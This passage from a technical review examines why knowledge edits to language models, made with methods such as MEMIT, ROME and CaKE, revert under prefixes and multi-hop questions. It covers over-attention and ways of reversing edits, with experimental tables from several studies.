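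One edit changes Michael Jordan's sport from basketball to soccer. A sentence that names the original answer describes him playing basketball in high school. A sentence that is only related to it mentions FIBA, the international basketball federation. The table shows how often the edits succeeded after 1,000 edits with each method:

| Text before the prompt | MEMIT, Llama 3 | PMET, Llama 3 | MEMIT, Mistral | PMET, Mistral |
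|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90.9% | 79.1% | 86.5% | 81.6% |
| Names the original answer | 46.4% | 36.0% | 50.5% | 41.5% |
| Word related to the original answer | 72.7% | 57.6% | 71.0% | 56.7% |
| Word related to the subject | 82.2% | 65.7% | 78.0% | 63.9% |

Naming the original answer in the prompt caused the largest drop in edit success. A related word caused a drop 41% to 62% as large, so edits can fail even when the model cannot copy the original answer from the prompt.

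Mentioning an answer in the prompt can override a fact that a model has stored. Without a prefix, the unedited Llama 3 model met the test for a successful edit on 1.3% of prompts. That figure rose to 40.1% after a sentence that named the new answer, and to 13.0% after a sentence with a word related to it. This effect very likely contributed to the reversions that Xie and colleagues found.

The drops in the table overstate reversion because Park and colleagues counted an edit as successful only if the model mentioned the new answer and never mentioned the original one in up to 50 tokens of output. An edit therefore counts as a failure if the model gives some third answer, or gives the new answer and later mentions the original one. After one edit, the model said that Jalil Lespert's mother tongue was Dutch, then added that he also understood French, the original answer.

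A few of the related words also contain the original answer. The researchers allowed this when they could not avoid it, as with "WikiProject Football" where the original answer is "football".

A separate comparison checked only the first ten tokens, which helps with the problem of later mentions. After MEMIT edits to Llama 3, the success rate was 86.5% with a word related to the original answer, 88.2% with a random word and 92.4% with an unrelated sentence. The related word lowered the rate by about 6 points compared with the unrelated sentence, but by less than 2 points compared with the random word.

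The difference was larger when the same sentences appeared as a user's message in a chat, with rates of 73.9%, 85.2% and 87.4%. An edited chatbot may therefore be more fragile than it appears in tests on plain text. Park and colleagues suggest that training on conversations makes models pay more attention to what users write.

### Recall through a related word

Even when the prefix leaves out the original answer, the model may not be recalling the edited fact. In an example from Park and colleagues, an edit changes Tim Cook's employer to Amazon. If the question "Who's in charge of developing the iPhone?" comes before "Tim Cook, who works for", the edited model answers "Apple". Within the prefix, the model attends most to "iPhone", and the logit lens shows "Apple" becoming more likely in the later layers.

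The model could be getting "Apple" by recalling a different fact from its weights, one about the iPhone that the edit was never meant to change. Geva and colleagues found an attention head in GPT-2 XL that maps the similar word "iPod" to "Apple". To rule this out, one could put the same question before a prompt about someone with no connection to Apple and see how often the model still says "Apple".

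Attention scores are consistent with this explanation. In the unedited Llama 3 model, the word related to the original answer received more attention than any other word in the prefix 61.8% of the time, compared with about 21% expected by chance. After MEMIT edits, it did so 59.1% of the time. These scores are averaged over all heads and layers, so they don't show what information any single head drew from the word.

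### Making an edit hold in more contexts

Park and colleagues also developed an editing method, CoRE, that extends MEMIT. MEMIT chooses its new value by trying the prompt after several short prefixes, which begin with common words such as "The" or "Because". CoRE instead uses sentences built around the subject, the original answer and the new answer. It also adds a penalty to the usual objective:

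penalty = (λ / LD) Σ_l Σ_{i<j} ‖h_i(l) − h_j(l)‖²

- h_i(l) and h_j(l) are the model's vectors at layer l with two different prefixes.
- L is the number of layers included, and D is the length of each vector.
- λ sets the strength of the penalty.

The penalty is small when the edit leads to similar vectors whatever comes before the prompt. In Llama 3, CoRE raised the success rate from 46.4% to 55.4% when the prefix named the original answer, and from 72.7% to 83.1% when it contained only a related word. Using the different prefixes without the penalty gave 49.8% and 80.1%, so the penalty accounts for more of the improvement when the prefix names the original answer. Specificity and scores on general tests stayed about the same as with MEMIT.

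Like MEMIT, CoRE changes only MLP weights. In terms of the earlier inequality, fE > U, it seems to strengthen the subject's contribution or preserve more of it in new contexts, while leaving the unedited sources of the original answer unchanged. Part of the problem is therefore that the edit takes effect too weakly after a prefix. But almost half of the edits still failed when the prompt contained the original answer.

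Another MEMIT-like method, EMMET, reached 78.0% on those prompts, but its edits lowered the model's average score on general tests from 49.9% to 7.4%.

### One prefix for all facts

The clearest evidence against copying as a full explanation comes from a prefix that cannot contain the answers. In *The Truth Beneath the Tokens*, Baser, Yeo and colleagues (2026) trained a single prefix to bring back original answers in an edited model. The prefix is 16 vectors that enter the model like ordinary token embeddings. They optimised it on 1,000 edited facts and tested it on 1,000 others for which the model had also learned new answers.

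They repeated this with GPT-2 XL, GPT-J and Llama 3 8B, and with five editing methods, including MEMIT and AlphaEdit. On average, the prefix restored the unedited model's top prediction for 80.07% of the test facts. The same 16 vectors cannot specify a thousand different answers, so the information about each fact must have come from the edited model.

A version made of ordinary text tokens restored 49.0%. An automated search chose these tokens, and they do not form sentences that a user would write. The result shows that the original answers can still be recovered, but it does not show that they often return in normal use.

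The prefix also weakened MEMIT edits. If ΔW is the change to an MLP layer's output matrix and k is the key at the last subject token, the edit adds ΔWk to the layer's output. The prefix changed k so that the size of this contribution, summed over the edited layers, fell by 82% in GPT-2 XL, 87% in GPT-J and 64% in Llama 3.

The original answer could therefore return without copying or a separate route. If ΔWk is close to zero, the edit has almost no effect, and the rest of the model can produce the original answer as usual. The attention heads would still carry "radium" to the final position, but only because the subject's vector again supported it. This could partly explain Xie and colleagues' finding that prefixes weaken the new answer at the subject.

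The internal vectors support this account. Without the prefix, the final-layer vectors at the last token of the prompt had a cosine similarity of only 0.66 to 0.80 between edited and unedited models. Adding the same prefix for both models raised the similarity to about 0.99. The original answer also gained probability in the later layers, much as it does in an unedited model.

But Baser and colleagues found a similar reduction in ΔWk for facts that the prefix failed to restore, so a weaker edit cannot be the whole explanation. They state that their measurements do not establish a cause. The trained prefixes also raised the share of correct answers in unedited models, from 35.8% to 55.1% on average. Some of the restored answers may therefore appear because the prefix makes the model more likely to recall facts in general.

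## Two-step questions: recall in layers above the edit

A question that doesn't mention the original answer can still bring it back if the model has to work out the edited subject itself. *Locate-then-edit for Multi-hop Factual Recall under Knowledge Editing* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of an edit that changes Spain's capital from Madrid to Hartford. The edited model answers "Hartford" when asked for the capital of Spain, but it still answers "Madrid" when asked for the capital of the country where Pablo Picasso holds citizenship.

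The second question combines two facts, Picasso's citizenship and Spain's capital. Spain is the "bridge entity" because it is the answer to the first step and the subject of the second. The word "Spain" never appears in the prompt.

### Why the edit can miss the question

In the direct question, the token "Spain" passes through the edited MLP layers and produces a key that matches k∗. The two-step question probably works differently:

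1. The lower layers process "Pablo Picasso". The edit is in these layers, but no token there produces a key for Spain, so β is close to zero and the edit has little effect.
2. Around the middle of the model, information about Spain reaches the final position.
3. Higher layers use this information to retrieve the capital. Their weights are unchanged, so they can still supply "Madrid".

This explanation builds on work with unedited models. *Hopping Too Late* (Biran, Gottesman and colleagues, 2024) studied prompts such as "The spouse of the performer of Imagine is". The models identified John Lennon in early layers and retrieved Yoko Ono only in later ones. The alternative paths that Hochman and colleagues found also reach into higher layers, but they process a subject named in the prompt.

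Zhang and colleagues looked for the same order in GPT-J. At the final position, the logit lens showed the bridge entity peaking in layers 15 to 17 and the final answer in layers 21 to 24. Removing the bridge entity from the vector in layers 17 to 19 made the final answer less likely, while removing an unrelated word had no clear effect.

They also conclude that MLP layers do the late retrieval, but the evidence for this is weaker. They removed the bridge entity from an MLP layer's output and read the answer's probability from that same output. "Spain" and "Madrid" are related words, so removing one could lower the other's probability even if the layer had not used Spain to look up Madrid.

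In *CaKE*, Yao, Fang and colleagues (2025) tested the order by changing the bridge entity. For a question about the currency of the country where the Eiffel Tower stands, they replaced the information about France at the final position with information about China, which should change the answer to "renminbi". Such replacements worked in 85% of cases in LLaMA3-8B-Instruct and 97% in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, so the later layers use the bridge entity to find the answer.

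### First-step and second-step edits

If this explanation is right, an edit in low layers should work better when the edited fact comes first, and an edit in high layers should work better when it comes second. In "The mayor of the capital city of Spain is", for example, the prompt names Spain, so a low-layer edit to Spain's capital can take effect at once. Three studies compared the two positions using MQuAKE, a dataset of questions that chain two to four facts. WISE, one of the methods they tested, stores new facts in a second copy of a late MLP layer and switches to it when the input resembles an edited fact.

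| Study | Model | Edit | Accuracy, edited fact first | Accuracy, edited fact second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | GPT-J | PMET, layers 3–8 | 64.29% | 2.93% |
| He and colleagues | GPT-J | ROME, layer 5 | 28.3% | 3.9% |
| He and colleagues | GPT-J | ROME, layer 20 | 3.3% | 10.0% |
| Yao and colleagues | LLaMA3 8B | ROME, layer 5 | 16.66% | 7.81% |
| Yao and colleagues | LLaMA3 8B | WISE, late layer | 49.85% | 67.36% |

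The results follow the expected pattern in all three studies. In the first study, the unedited model gave the original answer to 50.62% of the questions in one set and 41.72% in the other, so a difference in difficulty between the sets cannot explain most of the gap.

*On the Limitations of Rank-One Model Editing in Answering Multi-hop Questions* (He, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports the ROME results on GPT-J. These results understate the advantage of editing the higher layer, because edits there are less reliable in general. The model correctly answered 28.1% of rephrased direct questions about the second fact after an edit at layer 20, compared with 79.7% after an edit at layer 5. Divided by those rates, success on two-step questions is about 5% for layer 5 and 36% for layer 20.

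Zhang and colleagues also counted how often the original answer returned, which low accuracy alone does not show. On 786 questions where the edits came at the end of the chain, the unedited GPT-J gave the original answer 44.27% of the time. A PMET edit barely lowered this rate, to 41.85%, and the edited model gave the new answer only 6.52% of the time.

### Adding edits to later layers

Zhang and colleagues designed the IFMET method to change the later recall as well. It first makes an ordinary PMET edit in layers 3 to 8 of GPT-J. It then edits MLP layers 16 to 20 at the final position, using a two-step prompt such as "The capital city of the country where Barcelona is located is".

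On the 786 questions, the share of new answers rose to 33.38% and the share of original answers fell to 24.25%. IFMET did not help when the edited facts were only in the middle of a longer chain, where the share of new answers was 15.28%, compared with 16.09% for PMET.

The researchers then changed one part of the second edit at a time, using a smaller set of questions:

| Version tested on GPT-J | Accuracy on multi-step questions |
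|---|---|
| PMET alone | 15.94% |
| IFMET | 28.38% |
| Second edit in low layers instead | 15.07% |
| Second edit with one-step prompts | 17.69% |
| Second edit not at the final position | 18.12% |

Two-step prompts alone do not explain the improvement, because the same prompts did not help when the second edit was in low layers. LLaMA-2 7B improved by a similar amount, from 16.38% to 28.38%. However, specificity in GPT-J fell from 78.60% to 69.87%.

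Yang, Fan and colleagues (2025), in *ACE*, also found that later layers matter. Their method edits both the MLP neurons that respond to the bridge entity and the later neurons that promote the final answer. Performance fell by 40.45% when they left out the layers containing the later neurons, and by 16.51% when they left out the layers containing the earlier neurons.

He and colleagues tried a simpler remedy, Redundant Editing. They ran ROME separately on six layers of GPT-J between layers 5 and 20, then put all six edited layers into the same model. Compared with editing layer 5 alone, this raised accuracy from 3.9% to 39.8% when the edited fact was the second step of the question, but lowered it from 28.3% to 23.3% when the edited fact was the first step.

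Much of that gain may not reflect better two-step recall. Each ROME edit is strong enough to work alone, and six together damaged the model. The generated text became much more repetitive, and specificity on CounterFact fell from 76.3% to 17.0%, so the new answer usually spread to other subjects. A model that outputs "Hartford" for most capitals will also output it for the capital of Picasso's country, without identifying the country as Spain.

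### Training the model to use the new fact

CaKE instead generates short exercises that require the new fact, then trains the model on them. Suppose an edit makes a person a citizen of Japan. One exercise describes several people in clothes of different colours, and the model has to give the citizenship of the person in green. It has to identify the person before it can use the new fact, so training on this exercise should make the fact available in later layers. Another exercise lists the page of a book that mentions each country. The model has to recall the person's new citizenship first, then find the page for that country.

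The training uses LoRA, which learns small additions to the weights and leaves the original weights fixed. Yao and colleagues add these to the MLPs in all layers. The table gives their results on one version of MQuAKE. "Single" is accuracy on the separate steps, and "multi" is accuracy on the full questions.

| Method | LLaMA3 8B, single | LLaMA3 8B, multi | Qwen2.5 7B, single | Qwen2.5 7B, multi |
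|---|---|---|---|---|
| ROME | 86.8% | 17.6% | 75.4% | 10.7% |
| MEMIT | 76.3% | 11.5% | 82.6% | 11.1% |
| IFMET (reimplemented) | 81.9% | 23.2% | 83.7% | 25.7% |
| LoRA on plain facts | 66.0% | 27.6% | 35.1% | 24.9% |
| CaKE | 90.6% | 57.3% | 90.6% | 61.4% |

CaKE was more than twice as accurate on the full questions as every other method in the table. Some of its lead over plain LoRA comes from learning the single facts better, especially in Qwen. In LLaMA3 70B, plain LoRA learned the single facts almost as well as CaKE (93.1% and 93.5%), and CaKE's lead on the full questions was smaller, at 65.4% to 53.2%. Scores on general tests stayed close to those of the unedited models.

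CaKE improved two-step recall without changing attention weights, but a newer method, MCircKE, does change them. In *Addressing the Reasoning Gap*, Zhao, He and colleagues (2026) first search for the heads and MLP layers that matter most for a multi-step question, then train LoRA additions only in those components. On GPT-J, MCircKE scored 59.3% on multi-step questions, compared with 56.3% for CaKE and 23.2% for ROME.

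In a test on 1,000 cases with GPT-2 Large, training all MLP layers gave a score of 26.0% on multi-step questions, training the whole model gave 39.3%, and training only the selected components gave 67.7%. Attention may therefore help in this model. But the method selects components using the chain of facts behind the test question, and someone editing a model usually won't know which questions will follow. The study also did not train the selected MLP layers without the selected heads, so it doesn't show how much of the 67.7% depends on attention.

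### Three possible causes

Failures on two-step questions can have different causes:

- **Late recall of the old fact:** The model works out "Spain", and a later layer supplies "Madrid".
- **New fact present but unused:** The model has the new fact but does not carry it through to the final answer.
- **Shortcut:** The model goes directly from "Picasso" to "Madrid" without working out "Spain".

The first and third causes can produce the same answer, so counting original answers cannot tell them apart. This is a problem for the main study of shortcuts, *Investigating Multi-Hop Factual Shortcuts in Knowledge Editing of Large Language Models* (2024). In its example, an edit changes the host of the next Olympic Games from Japan to France, but the model may still name Asia as the host's continent. Ju, Chen and colleagues counted a failure as a shortcut whenever the edited model answered every single-step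 question correctly but gave the original final answer, a definition that late recall would also meet. With ROME, such failures occurred for at least one of three wordings of the question in 14.57% of cases in GPT-J and 24.14% in LLaMA-2 7B.

Two further results support the shortcut explanation more directly. Cases that reverted on all three wordings tended to involve a first subject and a final answer that often appear together in Wikipedia. When Ju and colleagues switched off MLP neurons that supported the answer to the full question, the failure rate on frequently paired subjects and answers fell from 32.10% to 25.36% in LLaMA-2 edited with ROME. However, neurons that support an answer such as "Asia" could belong to either route.

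Yao and colleagues found that many apparent shortcuts still depend on the bridge entity. They selected questions that LLaMA3 could answer even when the wording left out the first relation, then edited the first fact with AlphaEdit. About 65% of the answers changed to match the edit. Those answers would have stayed the same if the model had linked the subject directly to the answer. The other 35% could reflect shortcuts or other failures.

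Shortcuts may matter more in longer chains. In *Layer-Order Inversion*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) found that the final answer could become readable before the first bridge entity in unedited GPT-J and Llama3-8B. In four-step questions, the final answer became readable in Llama3-8B at layer 4.2 on average, and the first bridge entity at layer 5.6. They did not find this reversal in two-step questions, so the late-recall explanation has more support there.

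Unedited models provide the clearest evidence that a model can fail to use a fact. Yao and colleagues examined two-step questions that LLaMA3 answered incorrectly even though it had learned both facts. When the model could use the second fact in other questions, the bridge entity was readable at the final position in 59.8% of cases, but the correct answer in only 22.7%. When the model never used the second fact, the bridge entity was readable at that position in only 17.7% of cases. Copying the bridge entity there corrected many of these answers. Some failures after an edit may therefore reflect a weakness the model already had.

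An edit can also make the new fact too strong. A study by He and colleagues changed the world's tallest building from the Burj Khalifa to the Eiffel Tower, then asked which country the world's tallest building is in. The model sometimes answers such questions with the building instead of the country. After edits at layer 5, GPT-J answered 85 questions correctly, or 121 when the researchers removed the first step's answer (here, the building) from the options. Removing it in the unedited model raised the number only from 121 to 125. This test detects when the new fact blocks the final answer, which is a different failure from reversion to the original fact.

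The best evidence for late recall is that PMET did far better when the edited fact came first. A shortcut from the first subject to the final answer would bypass an edit to either fact, so it would not by itself explain this difference. However, the two sets contain different questions, so shortcuts could still be more common in one than the other.

Another study links reversion to how much of the old fact remains, but doesn't show where. In *Enhancing Multi-hop Reasoning through Knowledge Erasure in Large Language Model Editing*, Zhang, Fang and colleagues (2024) measured the original answer's logit on the direct question after ROME edits to GPT-J. The higher this logit was relative to those of other words, the more often the model gave the original answer to the multi-step question. But they added up the scores for all the facts edited per question, so a high total could also reflect a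 longer chain. The correlation could also arise because well-known facts have both higher logits and stronger shortcuts.

None of these studies shows whether "Madrid" comes from a late MLP layer or an attention head. IFMET's success is consistent with both, because a strong enough change to late MLP layers could override an answer from either source.

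## Measurements inside edited models: how attention carries the new answer

When a ROME or MEMIT edit works, attention has to carry the new answer from the last subject token to the final position. Holmov and colleagues go further and argue that the correction is an unusually strong signal, that attention above the edit concentrates on it, and that the original fact stays in the model but no longer reaches the output. This would explain why changing a single layer is enough even though the model can recall a fact by several routes.

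### Two ways a head can favour the new answer

With a head's attention weight w held fixed, as in the earlier calculation, an edit that changes the subject's vector from x to x + d changes the head's contribution by w W_OV d. But the edit can also change the weight by some amount Δw, because the head now scores a different vector. The full change is then

w W_OV d + Δw W_OV (x + d)

The first term comes from the new content that the head passes on, and the second is over-attention in the strict sense.

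A head's attention weights add up to 1, so more attention to the subject leaves less for the other tokens. If the subject's weight rises from 0.2 to 0.6, the combined weight of the other tokens falls from 0.8 to 0.4, and the head passes on half as much from each of them on average. This is one way an edit could suppress relation tokens' support for "radium", but it depends on Δw, which not every study of edited models measured.

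### One mask for many edits

Holmov and colleagues began by looking for weights that many different edits depend on. They trained a mask K, a grid of zeros and ones the same size as the edited matrix Ŵ. The masked model uses

Ŵ ⊙ K

where ⊙ multiplies the two entry by entry, so each zero deletes one weight. They trained one mask on 3,000 separate ROME edits and tested it on 1,700 others from the same ten relations. For MEMIT, they made 1,000 edits at once for training and another 1,000 for testing, and masked only the last edited layer.

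During training, the entries of K could take any value between 0 and 1, and the researchers rounded them afterwards. All other weights stayed fixed. The training loss was

loss = η D + max(0, S − 0.10) + max(0, 3 − G)

- D is the KL divergence, a measure of how far the masked model's predictions are from those of the unedited model, and η sets its weight.
- S is the share of weights that the mask deletes. Deleting more than 10% adds a penalty.
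- G is log P(original answer) − log P(new answer) in the masked model. The penalty disappears once the original answer is about 20 times as likely as the new one.

In the table, an edit counts as reversed if the original answer becomes more likely than the new one. Without the mask, at most 7.2% of edits were reversed. The last column uses a stricter test, whether the model's top-ranked word is the same as before the edit.

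| Method and model | Weights deleted in the masked layer | Reversed, training edits | Reversed, unseen edits | Same top word, unseen edits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ROME, GPT-2 XL | 10.0% | 83% | 82% | 77% |
| ROME, LLaMA-3.2 3B | 10.0% | 90% | 79% | 72% |
| ROME, Qwen2.5 7B | 15.3% | 87% | 68% | 66% |
| MEMIT, GPT-2 XL | 4.5% | 82% | 74% | 78% |
| MEMIT, LLaMA-3.2 3B | 8.8% | 87% | 78% | 65% |
| MEMIT, Qwen2.5 7B | 7.9% | 88% | 70% | 60% |

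The ROME masks also reversed 77% of edits in GPT-2 XL and 59% in LLaMA-3.2 for ten relations that were missing from the training set. Baser and colleagues trained masks for five MEMIT-type methods. A mask used on edits made with a different method restored the original top word for 56% to 79% of facts, so these edits have something in common. As with their trained prefix, the original answers must come from the model itself.

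It is less clear what the mask does to the edits. The edit barely changed most of the weights that the mask deletes. In GPT-2 XL, the average size of the change was 1.85 at the masked positions and 18.47 across the whole matrix. The MEMIT results are also surprising. MEMIT spreads its correction evenly over five layers, so the last should contain only about a fifth of it, and deleting that fifth would leave most of the edit in place. The mask therefore probably counteracts the edit as well as removing part of it.

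A simpler approach needed to delete more. Removing the 30% of weights that the edit had changed most reversed over 90% of edits.

The mask also has side effects. Perplexity measures how poorly a model predicts ordinary text. ROME edits had raised GPT-2 XL's perplexity from 17.8 to 44.5, and the mask lowered it to 25.7. After MEMIT edits to LLaMA-3.2, however, the mask raised perplexity from 10.8 to 12.5. When Baser and colleagues applied masks to unedited models, the masks interfered with ordinary recall in GPT-2 XL, whose accuracy on factual prompts fell from 21.7% to between 4.4% and 14.3%. Llama 3 8B's accuracy hardly changed.

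### Contributions layer by layer

Holmov and colleagues next used the logit lens to measure how much each attention and MLP layer contributed to the answer's logit, averaging over 1,000 facts. In GPT-2 XL, the MLP layer that ROME edits contributed 0.13 to the original answer before the edit and 4.55 to the new answer after it, 35 times as much. The attention layers above it also contributed far more after the edit.

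LLaMA-3.2 showed a smaller increase at the edited layer, then a sharp rise in attention contributions in layers 19 to 21. MEMIT made smaller changes at each edited layer, but attention contributions again rose in higher layers. The mask removed most of these increases in both models. In ROME-edited LLaMA-3.2, it also removed a rise in MLP contributions at layers 20 to 22, which suggests that those MLP layers had been responding to attention.

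The researchers call the increases over-attention, but they measured the attention layers' output, not how much weight the heads give to the subject. Heads that attend as before but pass on a stronger signal could produce the same increase. The result shows which layers deliver the new answer, but it doesn't separate the two terms in the equation above.

They also conclude that MLP layers above the edit continue to process the original fact, because contributions there follow similar curves for original and edited facts. But a layer that promoted "radium" before the edit and "krypton" equally strongly afterwards would also produce similar curves. Better evidence comes from GPT-2 XL after MEMIT edits, where the researchers tracked the original answer inside the edited model. The edited MLP layers supported it somewhat more than they had before the edit.

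The LLaMA results need extra caution. After ROME edits, the new answer had an average probability of 0.02% in LLaMA-3.2, compared with 87% in GPT-2 XL. A successful edit should make the new answer far more likely than 0.02%, so the LLaMA figure may be for the wrong token.

### Editing while the mask is active

To test whether edits can succeed without the masked weights, the researchers kept the mask in place while ROME made new edits. The success rate fell from 98% to 38%, with similar drops across relations. They conclude that edits need the mechanism that the mask disrupts.

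That conclusion is too strong. They trained the mask to defeat ROME edits, so its success against new ones is not surprising. They report no comparison with a random mask that deletes the same number of weights. ROME's formula also assumes that every entry in the matrix can be changed. If the mask deletes some of those entries, the layer no longer outputs exactly ROME's target value v∗, whatever the attention heads do. An editing method that took the mask into account might find another solution using the remaining weights, and 38% of edits succeeded even without such a method.

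### Measuring attention weights directly

*Revealing and Mitigating Over-Attention in Knowledge Editing* measured Δw and tested ROME edits to GPT-J on prompts where the new answer would be wrong. Some prompts were about another property of the edited subject. Others contained the new fact followed by a question about a different subject. For example, after an edit that moves the Eiffel Tower to New York, the prompt gives that location before a question about where the Louvre is. On this second type of prompt, the new answer had an average probability of 24.9% and the true answer 10.5%.

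The researchers compared the attention weights at the final position before and after each edit. Wrong answers were more likely when the weights had changed more, with a correlation of 0.62 for questions about other properties and 0.49 for questions about other subjects. Extra attention to the last subject token predicted errors better than extra attention to other tokens did. The size of the subject's vector was a much weaker predictor, with correlations of 0.31 and 0.01, respectively.

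They then ran the edited model with the unedited model's attention weights in ten consecutive layers. This lowered the wrong answer's probability by 54.0% on one kind of prompt and 89.6% on the other. The edited MLP weights stayed in place, so the change in attention must have caused much of the problem on these prompts.

### Restraining over-attention

The study's remedy is called Selective Attention Drift Restriction, or SADR. It adds a penalty when an editing method such as ROME searches for its new value:

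penalty = γ Σ_l Σ_{h ∈ H_l} KL(w_lh before ‖ w_lh after)

- w_lh is the set of attention weights from the final position in head h of layer l.
- H_l contains the heads that now give the last subject token more attention than any head in that layer did before the edit.
- γ sets the strength of the penalty.

SADR still changes only MLP weights when combined with ROME, but it favours a new value that attracts less attention. The first two rows of the table show how often the new answer was more likely than the original, and the other two show how often the true answer was more likely than the new one.

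| Prompts | GPT-J, ROME | GPT-J, ROME with SADR | Llama 3 8B, ROME | Llama 3 8B, ROME with SADR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Edited prompt | 99.88% | 99.76% | 99.88% | 99.82% |
| Paraphrases | 99.58% | 96.36% | 99.52% | 96.90% |
| Other properties of the subject | 11.94% | 27.75% | 29.38% | 47.67% |
| Other subjects, after the new fact | 30.42% | 49.35% | 52.21% | 58.51% |

SADR reduced the errors but did not come close to removing them. The unedited models scored 79.73% and 92.66% on questions about other properties.

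The first row matters most for Holmov and colleagues' argument. Edits succeeded almost as often with the penalty as without it, so they don't depend on the most extreme over-attention. Over-attention may still help an edit work when the prompt is reworded. With the penalty, the share of paraphrases on which the new answer failed to beat the original rose from 0.42% to 3.64% in GPT-J (second row).

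In another experiment, researchers made 100 ROME edits to GPT-2 XL but prevented the search for the new value from using its effect on attention weights, so the search could not optimize for increased attention. About half of the edits still gave the new answer a probability above 95%, while many others failed almost completely. Attention could still have shifted as a side effect in the successful half, but ROME seems to need extra attention for only some facts. This fits poorly with the idea that over-attention is the mechanism behind every edit.

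### Whether a reversed edit shows that the fact survived

Holmov and colleagues conclude from their mask that edits leave the original knowledge in the model. Much of this is true by construction, since ROME changes only one matrix. Anyone with a copy of the update can also subtract it to recover the original model exactly.

Youssef, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing and Reversing Edits in LLMs*, showed that something close to the layer's original output can often be recovered from the edited weights alone, even though ROME replaces that output, Wk∗, with v∗ on the edited prompt. They applied singular value decomposition to the edited matrix and removed its largest components. This works because a ROME update is a large rank-one addition, which tends to end up among those components. In GPT-2 XL, the largest component pointed in almost the same direction as the update (cosine similarity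 0.98). Removing that component alone restored the original next word for 87% of 310 edits, and removing 11 components restored it for 94.5%. The best restoration rates were 80% in GPT-J and Llama 3 8B, and 63% in Qwen2.5 7B.

Edits disappeared more often than original answers returned. With 15 components removed, Llama 3 gave the new answer on 6.5% of prompts, the original on 80.0%, and neither on about 13.5%. Sometimes the restored text only resembled the original. The unedited Llama 3 continued "Tim Tebow plays" with "for the New York Mets", and the repaired model with "for the New York Jets".

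These results are good evidence that the information behind an original answer survives an edit, even within the edited matrix, but they don't show that the model has a second route to it. Removing the large components makes the edited layer produce roughly its old output again, so "radium" can reach the final position in the usual way. The mask leaves the same uncertainty, because it also works by changing the edited layer's output.

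A better test for other routes would be to remove the edited layer's output at the subject, so that it supplies neither answer, and see whether "radium" still returns. The researchers would still have to allow for self-repair.

### Reversing some edits and keeping others

*Selective Knowledge Edit Reversal via Gated Singular Vector Shrinkage* shows that edits are partly separable inside the model, despite the shared mask. The researchers made 100 edits and tried to reverse 50 while keeping the other 50. Their method also starts from the largest singular components, but instead of deleting them, it learns a factor between 0 and 1 for each entry of their singular vectors. A penalty discourages changes at tokens other than the last subject token.

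After ROME edits to CounterFact facts in GPT-2 XL, the repaired model gave the unedited model's next word for 96% of the facts chosen for reversal and the edited model's next word for 74% of the other edited facts. The method worked less well on MEMIT edits to Llama 3 8B, where the figures were 59% and 55%. Part of each edit therefore seems to be specific to its fact, at least when a model contains only 100 edits.

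The researchers trained these factors on paraphrases, so they also tested them on the exact prompts used for the edits. On zsRE facts in Llama 3, the KL divergence from the unedited model fell from 9.24 to 1.15, so the reversal extended beyond the wording used in training.

Another of their tests suggests that edits mainly affect the first word of an answer. On the original prompts, the edited models' first word matched the unedited model's at most 7% of the time. When the researchers forced the edited models to start with the unedited model's word, 37% to 57% of the following words matched. Some of this agreement probably comes from grammar, because the forced word limits what can come next whether or not the model still recalls the fact.

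### Comparing successful and failed edits

*The Anatomy of an Edit* (Cao, Wang and Schütze, 2026) compared ROME and MEMIT with fine-tuning and with in-context editing, which states the new fact in the prompt and leaves the weights unchanged. If over-attention were specific to ROME and MEMIT, the other two methods should look different inside the model. The study used about 50 successful and 50 failed edits per method in GPT-2 XL and LLaMA2-7B, all targeting facts that the unedited model had answered correctly.

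For each attention or MLP output c at the final position, they calculated how much it raised the log-probability of an answer y:

C(y) = log P(y | h + c) − log P(y | h)

Here h is the residual stream just before the component adds its output. They then subtracted the unedited model's value from the edited model's value.

With all four methods, attention in the middle and upper layers did most to promote the new answer. MLP layers added little in GPT-2 XL and a modest amount in LLaMA2. Middle-layer attention and MLPs both made the original answer less likely.

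In-context editing is the most informative case because no edited MLP layer produces an amplified signal. Attention still promotes the new answer, probably because it has to move the answer from elsewhere in the prompt to the final position. Attention promoting the new answer is therefore not specific to ROME or MEMIT edits.

The finding about suppression seems to conflict with Holmov and colleagues' claim that MLP layers keep processing the original fact. Part of the conflict may come from the measure used. A log-probability depends on every answer's logit, so an answer can lose probability even if its own logit stays the same. If "radium" and "krypton" are the only two options and have equal logits, a component that raises the logit of "krypton" by 3 lowers the probability of "radium" from 50% to about 5%. Cao and colleagues would count this as suppression, but it would not show up in a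 measure based on logits.

### MEGA and prompts that express doubt

Cao and colleagues used their measurements to design MEGA, a method that changes vectors while the model runs and leaves its weights alone. For each edit, they collect vectors at the last token from two sets of prompts, one representing the model's current behaviour and the other the behaviour they want. They reduce the vectors to 512 dimensions and fit a map of the form

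m(h) = Ah + b

that turns the first set into the second. When a detector judges that a prompt concerns the edited fact, MEGA applies this map to the attention outputs and the residual stream they feed into. It does so in layers 15 to 40 of GPT-2 XL and 13 to 31 of LLaMA2-7B.

Their tests of 120 CounterFact edits included two prompts that challenge the new answer. The first rejects that answer and asks the model to think again. The second states the original fact, includes a reply that agrees and apologises, and then asks again. The table also includes SAKE, an earlier method that applies a similar map only to the last layer's residual stream.

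| Method | GPT-2 XL, edited prompt | GPT-2 XL, first doubt | GPT-2 XL, second doubt | LLaMA2, edited prompt | LLaMA2, first doubt | LLaMA2, second doubt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ROME | 100% | 36% | 7% | 100% | 3% | 41% |
| MEMIT | 81% | 25% | 3% | 100% | 12% | 54% |
| SAKE | 99% | 99% | 99% | 98% | 92% | 96% |
| MEGA | 99% | 100% | 100% | 99% | 100% | 97% |

ROME and MEMIT edits often failed when the prompt expressed doubt, and MEGA edits almost never did. But SAKE did nearly as well without changing attention outputs. Both methods apply their correction high in the model each time the fact is detected. A prefix can weaken an MLP edit by changing the key at the subject, but it doesn't weaken a correction made above that point in the same way. The timing of the correction could explain the robustness better than the choice to edit attention outputs.

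The comparison between components supports a role for attention. In layers 15 to 40 of GPT-2 XL, changing only attention outputs gave a 98% success rate on the edited prompt, while changing only MLP outputs gave 3%. In layers 31 to 47, attention outputs alone gave 21% to 23%, while including the residual stream gave 100%. Much of the answer has probably reached the final position before layer 31, so later attention outputs are no longer enough to change it.

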